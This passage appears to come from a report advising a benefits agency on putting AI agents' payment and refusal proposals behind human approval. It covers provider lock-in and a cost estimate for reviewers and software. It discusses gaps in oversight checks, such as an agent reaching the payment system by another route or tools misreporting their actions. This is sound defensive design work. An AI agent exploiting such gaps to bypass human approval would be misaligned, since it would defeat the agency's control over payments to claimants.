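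Having every agent send its proposals to one shared store would be simpler. Caseworkers would then have one queue, and the agency would have one set of rules. Each cloud would still need a rule that stops its agent from reaching the benefits and payment systems directly.

Acciarri and Sullivan recommend a shared identifier that follows a transaction through every system. As a check, they suggest picking a transaction at random and trying to reconstruct the whole chain. The agency could do this with one refusal a month, starting from its proposal number. It should also search for agents that staff have built with low-code tools, since the IT department may not know about them.

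### Preview features and lock-in

AWS closed Bedrock Agents to new customers in July 2026, when the service was less than three years old. Existing agents get no new models. The closure applies to each account separately, so even a long-standing customer can't create an agent in an account that hasn't used the service. That could disrupt testing, because many teams test in a separate account.

Previews carry more risk because a provider may change or withdraw them before release. The agency can use Greenlight or Google's semantic governance policies as extra checks, but its own gate should still enforce every refusal if one of them is withdrawn.

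CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) quotes two analysts on what buyers still don't know. Shashi Bellamkonda asks whether Greenlight would allow an action, block it or refer it to a person if no rule covered it. AWS also hasn't published terms for exporting rules, so customers may be unable to take theirs to another supplier.

Greenlight might reduce testing. According to Wheatley, AWS argues that customers need to test each rule only once, because a mathematical proof covers every situation. But Frank Dickson, the other analyst, notes that the proof assumes tools report their actions correctly. The permission check also covers only the gateway the customer specifies and doesn't check whether the agent can reach another. The agency would still have to try every route to the payment system and check that approved payments arrive.

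Lock-in matters less if the agency keeps its proposals, decisions and approval rules in its own database and runs its own executor. To move to another cloud, it would then have to replace the workflow engine's wait step and the gateway's blocking rules, but caseworkers would keep the same screen and the old records would stay readable. The agency should avoid leaving its only copy of a decision in a provider's conversation history or workflow log.

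### An illustrative estimate

Suppliers' time estimates are a weak guide to how much work it takes to build a gate. AWS estimates that moving a simple agent from Bedrock Agents to AgentCore takes hours, and warns that complex agents need significantly more coding. PolicyLayer advertises that customers can be "Live in minutes". These estimates cover moving or connecting an agent, but not the caseworkers' screen, the list of authorised reviewers or the tests on the payment system.

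The estimate for the agency is therefore based on assumptions, which the agency should replace with its own figures after a pilot. A person-month is one person's work for a month and is assumed to cost 10,000 euros.

| Work | Person-months | Cost in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | 2 | 20,000 |
| State and resumption | 3 | 30,000 |
| Approval application and identity | 3 | 30,000 |
| Records | 1.5 | 15,000 |
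| Tests | 1.5 | 15,000 |
| Legal and process work | 1 | 10,000 |
| Total | 12 | 120,000 |

Upkeep costs another 24,000 euros a year, which is 20% of the building cost and pays for 2.4 person-months of upgrades and repeated tests. The seven reviewers needed for 220 approvals a day each cost 60,000 euros a year, for an annual total of 420,000 euros.

The estimated building cost could easily be off by a factor of two. The work might take half the effort if Power Automate's forms suit the caseworkers and the payment system already supports idempotency keys, and could plausibly take twice the effort if the agency has agents on several clouds or an old benefits system that is hard to connect. In the next table, upkeep stays at 20% of the building cost.

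| Build effort | Build cost | Upkeep per year | Reviewers per year | Total over five years | Reviewers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved: 6 person-months | 60,000 | 12,000 | 420,000 | 2,220,000 | 95% |
| Expected: 12 person-months | 120,000 | 24,000 | 420,000 | 2,340,000 | 90% |
| Doubled: 24 person-months | 240,000 | 48,000 | 420,000 | 2,580,000 | 81% |

Doubling the build effort adds 240,000 euros over five years, while one more reviewer adds 300,000. The estimate of 8 minutes a case therefore affects the total cost more than the estimate for the software. At 12 minutes a case, the agency would need ten reviewers and pay 180,000 euros more a year.

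These totals exclude cloud charges, software licences, cover for holidays and illness, and the cost of replacing reviewers who leave. AWS reports that caseworker turnover exceeds 30% a year in some US states. At that rate, the agency would have to recruit and train about two new reviewers every year.

Not all of the 420,000 euros is new spending, because an agency that introduces an AI agent can make reviewers of some caseworkers who already decide claims. Their pay reduces the saving the agency can expect from the AI agent.

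### Where to save money

Good approval rules save the most money. If a person had to review all 2,000 daily proposals, the agency would need 56 reviewers, costing 3.36 million euros a year. Interception, which includes writing the rules, has a one-time cost of 20,000 euros and helps reduce the number of reviewers to seven.

Raising the payment threshold would also save money, but more mistakes would get through. If no payments waited for approval, three reviewers could handle the refusals, and the agency would save 240,000 euros a year by doing without the other four. If 3% of the 120 larger payments a day are wrong and caseworkers notice 60% of those, they stop about two a day, or roughly 520 in 240 working days. Reviewing these payments therefore pays for itself if each mistake stopped saves the agency about 460 euros on average. That seems likely for payments of at least 1,000 euros that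 go to the wrong person, but less likely for small errors in the amount. The agency should measure its losses from these mistakes before changing the threshold.

The three reviewers who handle refusals cost 180,000 euros a year. Cutting their jobs would be the worst way to save money, even if national law authorises automated refusals.

A better screen may be the best investment. Suppose the agency spends another three person-months on it, and caseworkers then need 7 minutes a case instead of 8 because they no longer have to search for documents. Six reviewers could then do the work of seven. The agency would spend 30,000 euros once and 6,000 a year on upkeep, and save 60,000 a year in pay, so it would recover the money in about seven months. The six reviewers would have slightly less time for quality checks and would have to cut second reviews from 11 a day to ten. However, if caseworkers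 saved the minute by reading less, they would miss more errors. The agency should therefore compare the share of seeded errors they catch before and after the change.

Cutting either the tests or the records would save 15,000 euros, the cost of one reviewer for three months. That saving is too small to justify the risk of lost payments or of refusals the agency can't defend in court.
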